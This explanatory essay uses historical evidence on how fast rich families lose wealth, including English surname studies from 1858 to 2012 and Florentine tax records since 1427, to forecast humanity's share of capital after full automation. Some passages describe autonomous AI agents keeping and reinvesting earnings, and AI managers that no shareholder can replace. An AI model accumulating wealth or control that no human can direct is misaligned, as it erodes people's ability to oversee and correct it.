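# What measured rates of elite wealth persistence imply for the human share of capital under AI growth

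## The forecast and why elite families are used as evidence

Economists and historians have long measured how quickly rich families lose their wealth relative to everyone else. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use those measurements to forecast how much of the world's capital people will still own once machines do most of the work. The human-owned capital share is the fraction of the value of all productive assets that belongs to people, directly or through firms, funds, foundations and states that people control. Productive assets include factories, farmland, data centres, software, patents and anything else that yields output or income. The share is now close to 100 per cent, because practically every asset with an owner ultimately has a human owner.

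Most people now live mainly on wages, so their job matters more to them than their share of the world's capital. Under full automation, machines could do all the work that people are now paid to do. Income would then come from owning capital, and people's economic position would depend on how large a share they owned and how fast that share shrank.

### Ownership, wages and inequality

Suppose a thousand people own assets worth $100 million between them and earn $10 million a year, $6.5 million of it as wages and $3.5 million as profit, rent and interest. Machines then take over every job. Their assets grow to $300 million and their yearly income to $30 million, none of it wages. The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to wages, falls from 65 per cent to zero. The human-owned capital share stays at 100 per cent, because the same thousand people own all the machines.

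In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) put capital's historical share of income in developed countries at 20 to 40 per cent, and they expect it to rise to 100 per cent once production no longer needs human labour. It may stop short of that, since people may still pay for human work. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of live concerts, where audiences pay partly to see a human perform. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years at about one in three, but adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments and charity.

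Inequality among humans is also separate from the human-owned share of capital. If one of the thousand owned everything and the other 999 nothing, the human-owned share would still be 100 per cent. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has it all). Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages vanished and every kind of capital earned the same return, income would become about as unequal as wealth is now, without changing the fraction of capital that humans own. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on AI that replaces labour, makes the same distinction in a note added later, because many readers thought its main concern was inequality between humans when it was in large part humanity's collective position.

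Only a non-human owner can lower the human share. If an AI-run company that answers to no person builds up $30 million of the $300 million, the human-owned share falls to 90 per cent, but people still hold $270 million, nearly three times what they started with. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) predicts roughly this outcome, in which humans grow richer while their fraction of the economy shrinks. A forecast of the share is therefore a forecast of relative position, and readers can infer little about living standards from it alone.

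Wages affect the human share of capital indirectly. Someone who has squandered an inheritance can take a job, save, and buy assets again, and so can a whole population. Without wages, they can rebuild their wealth only from returns on their remaining capital or from gifts.

### Who counts as an owner

National accountants had to answer this question long before AI. The System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for measuring economies, is built around "institutional units", which the UN Statistics Division describes as entities that can own assets, take on debts and enter into transactions in their own right. The two main kinds are people (singly or grouped in households) and "legal or social entities" such as companies, governments and non-profit institutions. An AI system is neither, so a statistician today would assign whatever it operates to the person, company or government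 behind it.

To calculate a human share from these units, one has to trace assets through legal entities to the people behind them, counting each asset once (the factory or the shares in the factory, but not both). A pension fund's holdings count as human-owned because its members have a claim on them. A foundation has no shareholders, but its holdings count because human trustees decide what it does with its money. State property counts as long as people control the state. A company or trust that no human could direct would not count, even if it had all the usual paperwork.

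That last case shows why legal title can be a poor guide. The UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025) distinguishes legal from economic ownership. The legal owner has the claim in law to an asset's benefits, while the economic owner bears the risks and takes the rewards of using it. An airline that flies a jet on a long finance lease is the jet's economic owner, though a bank holds the title. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control*, drew a related distinction between interests in an enterprise and powers over it. His example was a legal minor, who may own a business and have almost no power over it. Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle later documented the same division in major American companies, where shareholders had the interests and managers had most of the powers. Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*,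 examines how that came about.

So the human share can have two values at once, one by legal title and one by control. If a company's shareholders are all people, but its investments and dividends are set by AI managers that no shareholder can in practice replace, the company is wholly human-owned by title but not by control. Studies of elite families are evidence almost entirely about title. *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858-2012* (Clark and Cummins, 2014), for instance, measures each person's wealth by the value that the probate registry, which records wills and estates, put on their estate at death. Such records would not show whether heirs who still owned everything had lost all control over it.

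### The analogy with past rentier classes

A rentier class, such as a landed aristocracy, lives on rent, interest and dividends from what it owns. After full automation, humanity as a whole would be in a similar position, supplying little or no labour and living on the output of an economy that other agents run. Earlier rentier classes also began with most of the capital, and historians can observe how fast their share fell. The simplest form of the analogy assumes that the human share would fall at the same rate. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* makes this argument from the decline of the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution.

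Elite families are used as evidence mostly because they left centuries of wills, tax rolls and land registers, whereas nobody has ever observed a population of non-human owners. These records also help test a rival intuition. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the view that after AI takes over the work, the economy may grow spectacularly while the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was. That view gains some support if past owners typically kept their share for centuries, but looks much weaker if they typically lost it within a lifetime or two.

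Researchers disagree about which of these happened. Becker and Tomes concluded in *Human Capital and the Rise and Fall of Families* (1994, first published in 1986) that almost all the advantages of ancestors disappear in three generations. The economic historian Gregory Clark argues that families far above the average take many hundreds of years to return to it, whatever the social system. Solon quotes both claims in *What Do We Know So Far About Multigenerational Mobility?* (2018) and doubts that either is a general law.

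Part of the gap arises because the two claims are about different things, and neither is directly about how long a fortune lasts. Becker and Tomes's claim is about earnings. They wrote that wealth "appears to regress less rapidly", but considered their data too thin to be sure. Clark's claim is about latent status, an unobserved family trait that he infers from outcomes such as wealth and that persists across generations more strongly than any of them.

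How persistent elite wealth looks also depends on the baseline. InvestmentNews' *What history says about the fleeting fortunes of America's wealthiest families* reports a finding by Kalsi and Ward that 93 per cent of people whose grandfather was in the top 1 per cent of wealth holders were not in the top 1 per cent themselves. If grandfathers made no difference, the figure would be 99 per cent, so these grandchildren were about seven times as likely to be in the top 1 per cent as they would have been by chance.

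### How researchers measure persistence

The most common measure is the intergenerational elasticity, usually written *b*: the fraction of a family's proportional wealth advantage that passes, on average, to the next generation. Clark and Cummins estimate it from the equation

child's wealth = *b* × parent's wealth + chance,

where both wealth figures are logarithms, measured from the average of their own generation. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so *b* works on multiples. Take a family with 16 times typical wealth. If *b* is 0.5, its children can expect 4 times typical wealth (the square root of 16), its grandchildren twice, and its great-grandchildren about 1.4 times.

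That drift toward the average is called regression to the mean, and it also lifts the descendants of the poor. It occurs whenever *b* is less than 1. Becker and Tomes note that if *b* were 1 or more, inequality would grow without limit.

The half-life is the time an advantage or a share takes to fall by half. For an advantage in logarithms, it equals 30 × ln(0.5) / ln(*b*) years, using Clark and Cummins's 30-year generation. The table follows the family with 16 times typical wealth at three values of *b*. The lowest is the ceiling that Becker and Tomes assumed for earnings. The other two come from Clark and Cummins, who found 0.43 to 0.50 when they linked individual fathers to their children and about 0.75 when they grouped people by rare surname.

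| *b* | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren | After 150 years | Half-life of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.0 times | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.03 times | 23 years |
| 0.50 | 4.0 times | 2.0 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 30 years |
| 0.75 | 8.0 times | 4.8 times | 3.2 times | 1.9 times | 72 years |

A difference in *b* that looks modest can therefore determine whether a family is nearly ordinary after three generations or still almost twice as rich as a typical family after five. The half-life in the table applies to the logarithm of a family's wealth advantage, not to its share of total wealth. Going from 16 times typical wealth to 4 times halves the logarithm, but it cuts the family's share by about three quarters if its numbers keep pace with the population.

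Rank correlation measures how closely children's place in the wealth ranking follows their parents' place, regardless of the amounts they own. It runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (the same order in every generation). Brookings' *Measuring relative mobility, part 1* gives American estimates for income. Children from a family 10 percentiles higher rank about 3.4 percentiles higher, while children from a family with 10 per cent more income have about 4 per cent more income themselves.

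The elasticity and the rank measure can diverge. Brookings borrows an example with two types of worker, one earning $90,000–$110,000 and the other $25,000–$45,000, in which every child ends up the same type as the parent. If the gap narrows in the children's generation, so that the types earn $80,000–$100,000 and $45,000–$65,000, the elasticity falls from 1.06 to 0.42. The rank measure stays at 0.73, and no family has changed places with one of the other type. McGee (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Economic Mobility*, finds that the elasticity also diverged from the rank measures in twentieth-century American data as inequality rose. A low elasticity after a war or a steep new tax may therefore mean that all large fortunes shrank while the old families stayed on top. This is less of a concern in Clark and Cummins's English data, because the spread of log wealth in the general population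 changed little between 1858 and 2012.

An elasticity also measures how fast wealth converges, but not the level it converges toward. Kim, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2025), in *Is intergenerational elasticity (IGE) a misleading measure of wealth mobility?*, re-analysed Clark and Cummins's data surname by surname and found that different surnames were heading toward widely different levels of wealth. This matters for the human share because a group can lose ground quickly and then settle at a comfortable level, or lose it slowly and end with almost nothing.

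### Wealth lost to other people

The main difficulty with the analogy is that past elites lost their wealth to other humans. When a duke sold land to a brewer, the human-owned share of capital did not change. The same holds for gambling debts, death duties and bad investments. The human-owned share was practically 100 per cent throughout the century and a half that Clark and Cummins cover, so their data contain no example of the decline that the forecast is about.

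Several causes of family decline cannot operate on humanity as a whole. Becker and Tomes stress that rich parents who have more children leave less to each, and that heirs often marry people poorer than themselves. Both spread wealth among more people without reducing the total that humans own. Regression to the mean likewise moves families toward a human average as long as humans own everything. The richest 1% of a country can keep the same share of its wealth for a century while the families in it change completely, so the decline of particular families does not imply the decline of their class.

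Other causes of elite families' decline could also apply to humans as a group. Humans might spend their capital faster than they replace it, or hold on to old kinds of asset while newcomers build more profitable ones. The outcome then depends on who keeps the newcomers' gains. Trammell and Patel expect AI entrepreneurs to be property, so their gains would go to human owners, whereas *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that independent AI agents will keep and reinvest some of what they earn.

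A forecast needs the rate at which existing owners lose their share of capital and the fraction of that loss that goes to non-human owners. Elite families provide evidence about the rate of loss. If existing owners lost 1 per cent of their share each year and all of it went to AI systems, the human-owned share would halve in about 70 years. If only a tenth went to AI systems and other people acquired the rest, halving would take about 700 years.

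## How a group's share of wealth falls: the arithmetic

Two models describe how owners' relative wealth falls. The regression model tracks a rich family's advantage over average families, which shrinks as its descendants' wealth moves toward the average. The growth-gap model tracks a group's share of all wealth, which shrinks whenever other owners' wealth grows faster. Most studies of elite families estimate the regression model, but forecasting the human-owned share of capital requires the growth-gap model. A yearly rate from one model has a different meaning in the other.

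### The regression model

Let M be a family's wealth as a multiple of average wealth, where "average" refers to the average of log wealth, as in Clark and Cummins's equation. Leaving chance aside, each generation multiplies the logarithm of M by *b*, so after *n* generations

ln(Mₙ) = *b*ⁿ × ln(M₀).

Equivalently, Mₙ is M₀ raised to the power *b*ⁿ. If *b* is 0.75, about what Clark and Cummins found for rare surnames, a family that starts with ten times average wealth has 5.6 times the average after one generation, 3.7 times after two, and 1.7 times after five. If *b* is 0.45, close to their result for individual fathers and children, the figures are 2.8, 1.6 and about 1.04.

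To turn *b* into a yearly rate, suppose that ln(M) shrinks at the same rate λ every year. Thirty years of shrinkage must have the same effect as one multiplication by *b*, so e^(−30λ) = *b*, and therefore

λ = −ln(*b*)/30.

This gives about 0.96 per cent a year for a *b* of 0.75 (half-life 72 years) and 2.7 per cent for 0.45 (26 years).

These percentages, like the half-lives, apply to the logarithm of the advantage. The family's wealth relative to the average falls at a rate of λ × ln(M) a year, so it falls faster for richer families.

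| Family's wealth | Yearly loss relative to the average, *b* = 0.75 | Yearly loss relative to the average, *b* = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times average | 4.4% | 12.3% |
| 10 times average | 2.2% | 6.1% |
| Twice average | 0.7% | 1.8% |

So the same *b* implies a rapid fall for a magnate and a slow one for a prosperous doctor, and the last part of an advantage takes a long time to disappear. *The Intergenerational Elasticity of What?* (Mitnik and Grusky, 2017) gives a formula for the number of generations until a family comes within a chosen distance *k* of the average: ln(*k*/ln(M₀)) divided by ln(*b*). With *k* set at 5 per cent, a family that starts at ten times the average needs about 13 generations, or 400 years, if *b* is 0.75, and about five generations if *b* is 0.45.

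That calculation assumes that the same *b* applies in every generation, which is doubtful for the lower figure, Clark and Cummins's father-to-child 0.43. Compounding it would give 0.19 between grandfathers and grandchildren and 0.08 over three generations. When Clark and Cummins linked the families directly, they found 0.29 and 0.26, though the three-generation figure comes from only 360 descendants. With these figures, the family with ten times average wealth would have about 2.0 times the average after two generations and 1.8 after three, compared with 1.5 and 1.2 under compounding.

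Their explanation is that wealth at death combines latent status with luck, and very rich people tend to have had both. Their children inherit none of the luck, so the first drop is steep. After that only status matters, and it is multiplied by about 0.72 each generation. On this account, a *b* of 0.45 fits a single generation well but gives poor estimates when compounded over several. The latent-status explanation is disputed, but the direct links are enough to show that the compounded figures are too low for these families.

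### The growth-gap model

Now divide all wealth between a group that owns H and other owners who hold A. The group's share is *h* = H/(H + A), and its odds, *h*/(1 − *h*), are simply H/A. If the group's wealth grows at a rate g_H and everyone else's at g_A, both continuously compounded, then after *t* years

odds = starting odds × e^(−γt), where γ = g_A − g_H.

Here γ is the growth gap, the yearly growth rate of other owners' wealth minus that of the group's wealth. For a given gap, the economy's overall growth rate does not affect the group's share. The share follows exactly the same path whether the group's wealth grows at 3 per cent and the others' at 8 per cent, or at 20 and 25 per cent.

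It also doesn't matter who the other owners are. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) treats capital owned by foreigners and capital controlled by autonomous AI as the same case, because a country's own people lose the income either way.

A group with 99 per cent of all wealth has odds of 99 to 1. Its share falls to one half when the odds fall to 1 to 1, which takes ln(99)/γ years, or about 4.6 divided by the gap γ.

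| Growth gap | Years until the share is 90% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 120 | 230 | 340 | 460 |
| 5% a year | 48 | 92 | 136 | 184 |
| 20% a year | 12 | 23 | 34 | 46 |

The share follows an S-curve, falling so slowly at first that it looks stable. With a gap of 5 per cent, it falls by only 0.05 percentage points in the first year and is still 97.3 per cent after twenty years. By the time it reaches one half, it is falling by 1.25 points a year. A straight line fitted to the first two decades would put the halfway point several centuries too late.

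The starting share matters too, though less than the gap does. A group facing a 5 per cent gap takes 138 years to fall to one half if it starts at 99.9 per cent, 46 years longer than if it starts at 99. At exactly 100 per cent the odds are infinite and the formula does not apply, because other owners must have some wealth before it can grow.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, derive the same kind of result for competing investors. In each period of their model one of several outcomes occurs, and investors divide all their wealth among assets that pay off in different outcomes. If investors never change how they divide it, the logarithm of the ratio between two investors' wealth changes in the long run at a constant average rate, which depends on how closely each investor's division matches the true probabilities. If two outcomes have probabilities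 of 60 and 40 per cent, the wealth of an investor who splits money 60–40 will grow faster than that of one who splits it evenly, by about 2 per cent per period on average. An even splitter who starts with 99 per cent of the wealth would typically hold only half after about 230 periods, without any theft or tax and despite making a reasonable bet.

They also prove that, when the gap changes over time, an investor keeps a positive share only if the accumulated shortfall against every rival stays below some fixed limit. Any permanent gap, however small, therefore takes the share to zero, but a gap that fades fast enough does not. If a 5 per cent gap halves every twenty years, the shortfall adds up to about 1.44, and a group that starts with 99 per cent of wealth levels off at about 96 per cent. If the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/*t*, the shortfall grows without limit and the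 share still goes to zero, although this may take an extremely long time.

The model follows a fixed group of owners and their heirs, whereas statistics on "the top 1 per cent" follow a changing one. In *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares*, Gomez (2023) splits the growth of a top share into three parts: the members' own wealth growth relative to the economy, entries and exits as people change rank, and the effects of death and population growth. Only the first part corresponds to a growth gap, so a top share can rise while old fortunes gain very little. Zheng (2019), in *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, used a panel of top American fortunes from 1982 to 2018 and attributed about half of the rise in wealth inequality over short horizons to new entrants, and more than 80 per cent over longer ones.

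### What makes up the growth gap

Leaving wages aside, as full automation would, a group's wealth grows by its return on capital, minus what it spends, minus what it hands over to outsiders. Write *r* for the yearly return after costs, *c* for yearly spending as a fraction of wealth, and *x* for the fraction of the group's wealth that passes to outsiders each year through taxes and gifts. Then

γ = (r_A − r_H) + (c_H − c_A) + *x*/(1 − *h*).

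Differences in spending alone can produce a substantial gap in how fast wealth grows. If everyone earns 6 per cent, but people spend 4 per cent of their wealth each year and other owners spend 1 per cent, people's wealth grows 3 points more slowly, and a 99 per cent share falls to one half in about 153 years. This qualifies an argument that *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses, in which equally good AI advisers give everyone the same rate of return and so freeze the distribution of wealth. Equal returns freeze shares only if everyone also spends the same fraction of their wealth. Owners who spend on food, housing and holidays need a higher return to keep their share than owners without those expenses.

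Each percentage point of difference in return has the same effect. A lower return may come from worse judgement, as in the betting example, from fees, or from holding land and old firms while others own faster-growing kinds of capital.

A small transfer can create a large gap in growth rates when the recipients own little. Suppose people own $99 million and other owners $1 million, and each year people hand over 0.1 per cent of their wealth. In the first year, people lose $99,000 and the other owners' wealth grows by 9.9 per cent. The growth gap is therefore 10 percentage points, though it shrinks as the other owners get richer. The effect on people's share of wealth is simpler to calculate. If *x* is 0.1 per cent and both groups have the same rates of return and spending, the share falls by 0.1 per cent of its current value each year and takes about 690 years to halve.

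Transfers reduce the human share much faster when other owners also earn higher returns or spend less. Suppose humans start with 100 per cent of capital, and other owners can out-earn or out-save them by 5 points a year. Without any transfer, the human share stays at 100 per cent. With a transfer of 0.1 per cent a year, it falls to one half in about 77 years, because the recipients reinvest each transfer at the faster rate. The forecast therefore depends both on whether people ever let non-human owners keep anything and on how fast those owners' capital would grow.

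Confiscation transfers wealth all at once. If someone seizes and keeps half the assets of a group that owns 99 per cent of wealth, the group's share drops to 49.5 per cent. A 5 per cent gap would take ninety years to produce the same loss. If a war instead destroys half the group's assets and leaves other owners unharmed, the group still holds 98 per cent of what remains.

For a single rich family, whose share of all wealth is tiny, *x*/(1 − *h*) is almost equal to *x*, so the components can be added up. Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) do this in *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, a polemic against the economist Thomas Piketty's forecast of ever-growing inherited fortunes. They list ten drains on family wealth, including low returns, management fees, taxes, bad investments, charity, legal battles, children and spending. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and each drain takes 1 point, the family's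 fortune shrinks by 5 per cent a year and halves in 14 years. These round numbers are illustrative and describe the size of the fortune, not its share of all wealth. If other people's wealth grew by 2 per cent a year, the gap would be 7 points.

When the group is all of humanity, consumption and lower returns still have their full effect on its share of wealth, but fees, taxes and gifts reduce that share only to the extent that the recipients are not human.

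### Division among heirs

Children are on the list because Arnott and colleagues expect splitting estates between two heirs to roughly halve each fortune in every generation. The split doesn't change the family's total wealth, though. Without this item, their example loses 4 per cent a year instead of 5, and the half-life lengthens from 14 years to 17.

Fernholz and Hagler (2024), in *Rising Inequality and Declining Mobility in the Forbes 400*, measure both total wealth and average wealth per heir for the families on *Forbes* magazine's list of the richest Americans. Seven children and grandchildren of the confectionery magnate Forrest Mars Sr. appear on the list in various years. For each year, the researchers add up the fortunes of the Mars heirs then listed and divide the sum by the number of heirs to get the average. If a grandfather's $70 billion were split equally among seven heirs,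 each would have $10 billion, a seventh of his fortune, but the family would still have $70 billion. Lists can make such a split look like a loss to the family, because they leave heirs whose portions fall below the cut-off out of the family's total.

Studies that average wealth over individuals, as Clark and Cummins's surname estimates do, count the division of an estate among heirs as a loss. A group's share of all wealth is its average wealth, as a multiple of the population mean, times its fraction of the population. Suppose an elite makes up 1 per cent of the population and owns on average ten times the mean, so that it holds 10 per cent of all wealth. A generation later, its average has fallen to 5.6 times the mean. If the elite is still 1 per cent of the population, its share has fallen to 5.6 per cent. If its members have had enough children to make it 2 per cent, its share has risen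 to 11.2 per cent, even though the heirs are on average poorer relative to the mean than their parents were.

Dividing an estate among heirs can reduce a group's total wealth indirectly. Several heirs who each keep up a large house will spend more than one heir would, and that spending widens the growth gap.

### Why average log wealth is not a share

Even with the population held fixed, *b* tracks the average of log wealth, not a group's share of wealth. Mitnik and Grusky point out that researchers have long interpreted the intergenerational elasticity of income as describing children's expected income, when the usual equation describes the geometric mean, which is found by averaging logarithms and converting back. The geometric mean is lower than the expected value whenever people's incomes vary (Jensen's inequality), and the same is true of wealth.

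If a family consists of two sisters with $4 million each, its total wealth is $8 million and its geometric mean is $4 million. If one sister loses $3 million to the other, they have $7 million and $1 million. The family's total and its share of the nation's wealth are unchanged, but its geometric mean falls to about $2.6 million. A study based on logarithms would report that the family had lost about a third of its wealth.

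A few large fortunes have little effect on a geometric mean, even when they make up most of the total. If nine cousins have $1,000 each and a tenth has $1 million, their geometric mean is about $2,000, while their ordinary average is about $101,000. An elite whose wealth had concentrated in a few branches could therefore look almost average when wealth is measured in logarithms and still hold a large share of the country's wealth.

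People with nothing raise the opposite problem, because zero has no logarithm. In Clark and Cummins's English records, about 85 per cent of adults who died between 1858 and 1887 left no probated estate, and the researchers assign them £5 each, half the legal minimum for probate. If they had assigned £1, the geometric mean for the whole population would have been about a quarter of its value and every rich surname would have seemed much further above the average, although the nation's total wealth would hardly have changed. The researchers needed some value for small estates, and they found a similar *b* when they used only the proportion of people with probated estates. But "ten times average" in logarithms is a poor guide to how much of the country a group owned.

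With enough information about the spread of wealth, one can convert between the geometric mean and the ordinary mean. If wealth is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve) and the standard deviation of log wealth is σ, the ordinary mean equals the geometric mean multiplied by e^(σ²/2). In 1994–2012 the rare surnames in the sample, rich and poor together, had a geometric mean about 1.5 times the population's. Their standard deviation of log wealth was 2.28, against 1.97 for the population. On the lognormal assumption, their ordinary mean would have been nearly three times the population's, so a small difference in spread nearly doubles their apparent advantage. This is only a rough indication, because real wealth has a thicker upper tail than a lognormal curve.

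### Why *b* does not apply directly to humanity

Regression to the mean moves a group's wealth only as far as the average. An elite that makes up 1 per cent of the population and holds 10 per cent of the wealth moves toward holding 1 per cent. Its growth gap shrinks as it approaches the average, and over the whole decline from ten times the average to the average, the gaps add up to ln(10), or about 2.3. If the growth gap is permanent, the share keeps falling toward zero. With a constant gap of 5 per cent a year, the elite's 10 per cent would be less than 0.1 per cent after a century and would continue to halve every 14 years.

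A more basic difficulty is that humanity has no advantage to regress from. When humans own everything, the average owner is the average human, so M equals 1 and ln(M) is zero. Multiplying zero by any value of *b*, including 0.75 or 0.45, gives zero, so the regression model predicts no change in humanity's position. It can't describe the first step away from full ownership, which is what the forecast is about.

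Counting AI systems as owners and measuring humanity's advantage over the enlarged average could repair this, but the result would depend on how many owners an AI system counts as. Suppose 8 billion people own nearly all capital alongside 8 billion AI agents. If every owner's wealth drifts toward the same average, the human share moves toward 50 per cent. If an operator runs the same software as 792 billion agents, the human share moves toward 1 per cent, although no asset has changed hands. This problem does not arise with families, because a census can count them.

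Family history can supply the growth gap only for a particular elite in a particular period. To apply that gap to humanity, one has to assume that AI owners would outpace people by as much as ordinary families once outpaced rich ones, and choose which rich families to use. The rates in the first table range from 0.7 per cent a year, for a family with twice the average wealth and a *b* of 0.75, to 12.3 per cent, for a family with a hundred times the average wealth and a *b* of 0.45. If humanity started with a 99 per cent share and the rate stayed constant, its share would fall to one half in about 690 years at the slower rate and 37 years at the faster one.

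## Surname studies across five to twenty generations

Most of the spread in those rates comes from whether *b* is set at about 0.45 or about 0.75. The higher value comes from surname studies, which let researchers follow rich families for longer than family trees usually allow.

English children normally take their father's surname, so people who share a very rare one are often related. Researchers can treat everyone with the same rare surname as one extended family, without knowing who descended from whom, and compare the average wealth of those who died in one generation with that of those who died in the next. Common surnames don't suit this method because by about 1800 they varied little in average status. Rare ones did vary, partly because their holders were related and partly by chance. Clark and Cummins count 92,000 surnames with 50 or fewer holders in the 1881 census of England, covering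 1.3 million people, or 5 per cent of the population. Some came with immigrants such as the Huguenots, French Protestants who arrived after 1685 (Bazalgette, Du Cane). Others were unusual spellings (Bigge) or names that had always been rare (Pepys).

### English surnames, 1858–2012

Clark and Cummins chose 634 surnames, each held by no more than 40 people in 1881. They took most of the richer names from a list of people who died between 1809 and 1839 leaving at least £100,000, and the poor names from long-term workhouse inmates and people charged with crimes in London and Essex. They sorted the names by the geometric mean wealth of holders who died between 1858 and 1887. A surname counted as rich if that mean was more than about 55 times the population's, and as prosperous if it was between about 4.5 and 55 times.

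The published article by Clark and Cummins covers 18,869 people. The group averages below come from their working-paper version, which covers 21,618. They are averages of log wealth, converted back into multiples. People with the surname Brown, a common name of average status, stand in for the population.

| Year of death | Rich surnames | Prosperous surnames | Poor surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1858–87 | 187 times average | 21 times | 0.53 times |
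| 1888–1917 | 27 times | 12 times | 0.65 times |
| 1918–52 | 9.8 times | 5.3 times | 0.64 times |
| 1953–87 | 5.3 times | 3.4 times | 0.90 times |
| 1999–2011 | 3.8 times | 2.9 times | 0.90 times |

After four generations, people with the rich surnames had lost nearly all of a huge advantage but were still almost four times as wealthy as average. In the last period, 61 per cent of adults in the rich group left an estate large enough for probate, against 43 per cent of all adults. But they were no longer rich in the ordinary sense, because by the fourth generation the average log wealth of both richer groups was below the 80th percentile of the population.

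The elasticity for each generation is the logarithm of its figure divided by the logarithm of the figure above it. For the rich surnames, the elasticity was 0.63, then 0.69, 0.73 and 0.80. For the rich and prosperous surnames together, it averaged 0.74, or 0.71 when Clark and Cummins used only the proportion of people with probated estates. The poor surnames started too close to the average to give a reliable estimate. For linked fathers and children, the elasticity was 0.43, or 0.50 for fathers with probated estates.

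The yearly rates varied much more than the elasticities. Between the midpoints of successive periods, the rich surnames' average fell relative to the population's by 6.4 per cent a year, then by 3.2, 1.7 and 0.9 per cent. If humanity's wealth grew more slowly than the rest by a constant gap equal to the fastest of these rates, its share would fall from 99 per cent to one half in about 70 years. At the slowest rate, which comes from the same group of surnames, the fall would take about 490 years.

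Part of the steep early fall is probably an artefact of how Clark and Cummins sorted the surnames. They used wealth in 1858–87, so a name could qualify as rich because a few holders happened to die unusually wealthy in those years. The next generation would then look poorer without any real decline. That would fit the first elasticity being low for the rich names but not for the prosperous names, where it was 0.81.

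Clark and Cummins found no sign that persistence weakened, even though the state began taxing inheritances heavily. The top rate of inheritance tax was 4.1 per cent for people who died in 1858–87 and averaged 69 per cent for those who died in 1960–93. Compulsory schooling, which began in 1880, made no visible difference either.

### The latent-status explanation

Clark and Cummins explain the gap between the linked and surname estimates by splitting wealth at death into latent status and luck. They write a person's log wealth, measured from the average, as

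*w* = *x* + *e*,

where *x* is latent status and *e* is luck, such as a good investment or a costly last illness. Children inherit latent status imperfectly and luck not at all:

child's *x* = *b* × parent's *x* + chance.

A researcher who links fathers to children observes only *w*. Let θ be the fraction of the variation in log wealth that comes from latent status. The linked estimate then equals θ × *b*, which understates *b* by the constant factor θ. If *b* is 0.72 and θ is 0.6, the estimate is 0.43, as in the English data.

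The expected elasticity over *n* generations is θ × *b*ⁿ, because the ancestor's luck distorts the comparison only once. The formula gives 0.31 for grandfathers and 0.22 for great-grandfathers, close to the 0.29 and 0.26 that Clark and Cummins found from direct links.

In a surname group of several hundred people, good and bad luck roughly cancel, provided the surnames weren't chosen because their holders were lucky or unlucky. The group's average wealth therefore reflects its average latent status and declines at the rate set by the true *b*.

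On these numbers, a man with 20 times average wealth would, on average, have latent status worth only about 6 times average wealth, and the rest would be luck. His children could expect 3.6 times average wealth, his grandchildren 2.5 times and his great-grandchildren twice. A surname group that averaged 20 times would instead fall to 8.6, 4.7 and 3.1 times over the same three generations, because none of its starting advantage was luck.

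In the model, grandfathers have no direct influence on a child's wealth, but their wealth helps to reveal the father's latent status, so it should improve a forecast of the child's wealth even when the father's wealth is known. Clark and Cummins predict a coefficient of 0.15 on the grandfather's wealth and find 0.14. With great-grandfathers added, they predict 0.06 and find 0.09. The father's coefficient fits less well, at 0.29 against a predicted 0.36. The grandfather result is weak evidence for latent status, since grandparents who gave money or help directly would also produce a positive coefficient.

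Clark and Cummins call the latent trait "social competence". As evidence for it, they report that the same surnames were still detectably over-represented at Oxford and Cambridge in 2010–12, and that this over-representation has declined with a persistence of about 0.73, similar to that of their wealth.

*How long do wealth shocks persist?* (Clark and Cummins, 2025) tests whether inherited money itself keeps families rich. Clark and Cummins argue that married couples in England before 1880 did not control their fertility, so the number of children they had was close to random. In richer families, that number strongly affected how much each child inherited, so children with few siblings got a windfall unrelated to their abilities. Three generations later, the windfall had no effect on their descendants' wealth. They conclude that wealth lasted because families passed on behaviour and abilities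 that help people accumulate and keep it.

If that is right, a *b* of 0.75 describes families that had both money and an above-average ability to keep it. People who own capital in an economy run by more capable machines would have the money without the advantage in ability, so they would be more like the heirs with a windfall. This is a reason to expect faster losses than the surname averages suggest. But some of the convergence among English heirs presumably came from the less fortunate ones catching up by working and saving, which they could not do under full automation.

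### Florence, 1427–2011

The longest surname comparison covers almost six centuries. In 1427 the Republic of Florence surveyed the property of about 10,000 families for tax purposes. *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run* (Barone and Mocetti, 2021) matched those records by surname to the city's tax returns for 2011. About 800 surnames appeared in both, and some 52,000 taxpayers in 2011 had one of them.

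Nobody can trace most of these people to a particular ancestor, so the researchers used a two-sample method. They estimated the typical log earnings of each surname in the 1427 records, adjusting for age and sex, then measured how closely the average log earnings of 2011 taxpayers with the same surname followed that estimate. They did the same for wealth. The measures are rough because 1427 earnings are estimated from occupation and 2011 wealth is estimated from income from property.

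The earnings elasticity was about 0.04, which means that people whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earn about 5 per cent more today than people whose surname was at the 10th. The wealth elasticity was lower, at 0.02 to 0.03, but wealth was so unequal in 1427 that the same comparison gives a 12 per cent difference in real wealth. Among surnames from the richest third in 1427, 37 per cent were in the richest third in 2011 and 28 per cent were in the poorest, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance for each. The remaining advantage is small but unlikely to be a coincidence. Barone and Mocetti shuffled the modern surnames at random a million times, and fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles gave an elasticity as high as the real one.

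Surviving for 584 years at all requires strong persistence in each generation. If a generation lasts about 30 years, there were about 19 of them, and a constant *b* has to satisfy

*b*¹⁹ = 0.04, so *b* ≈ 0.84.

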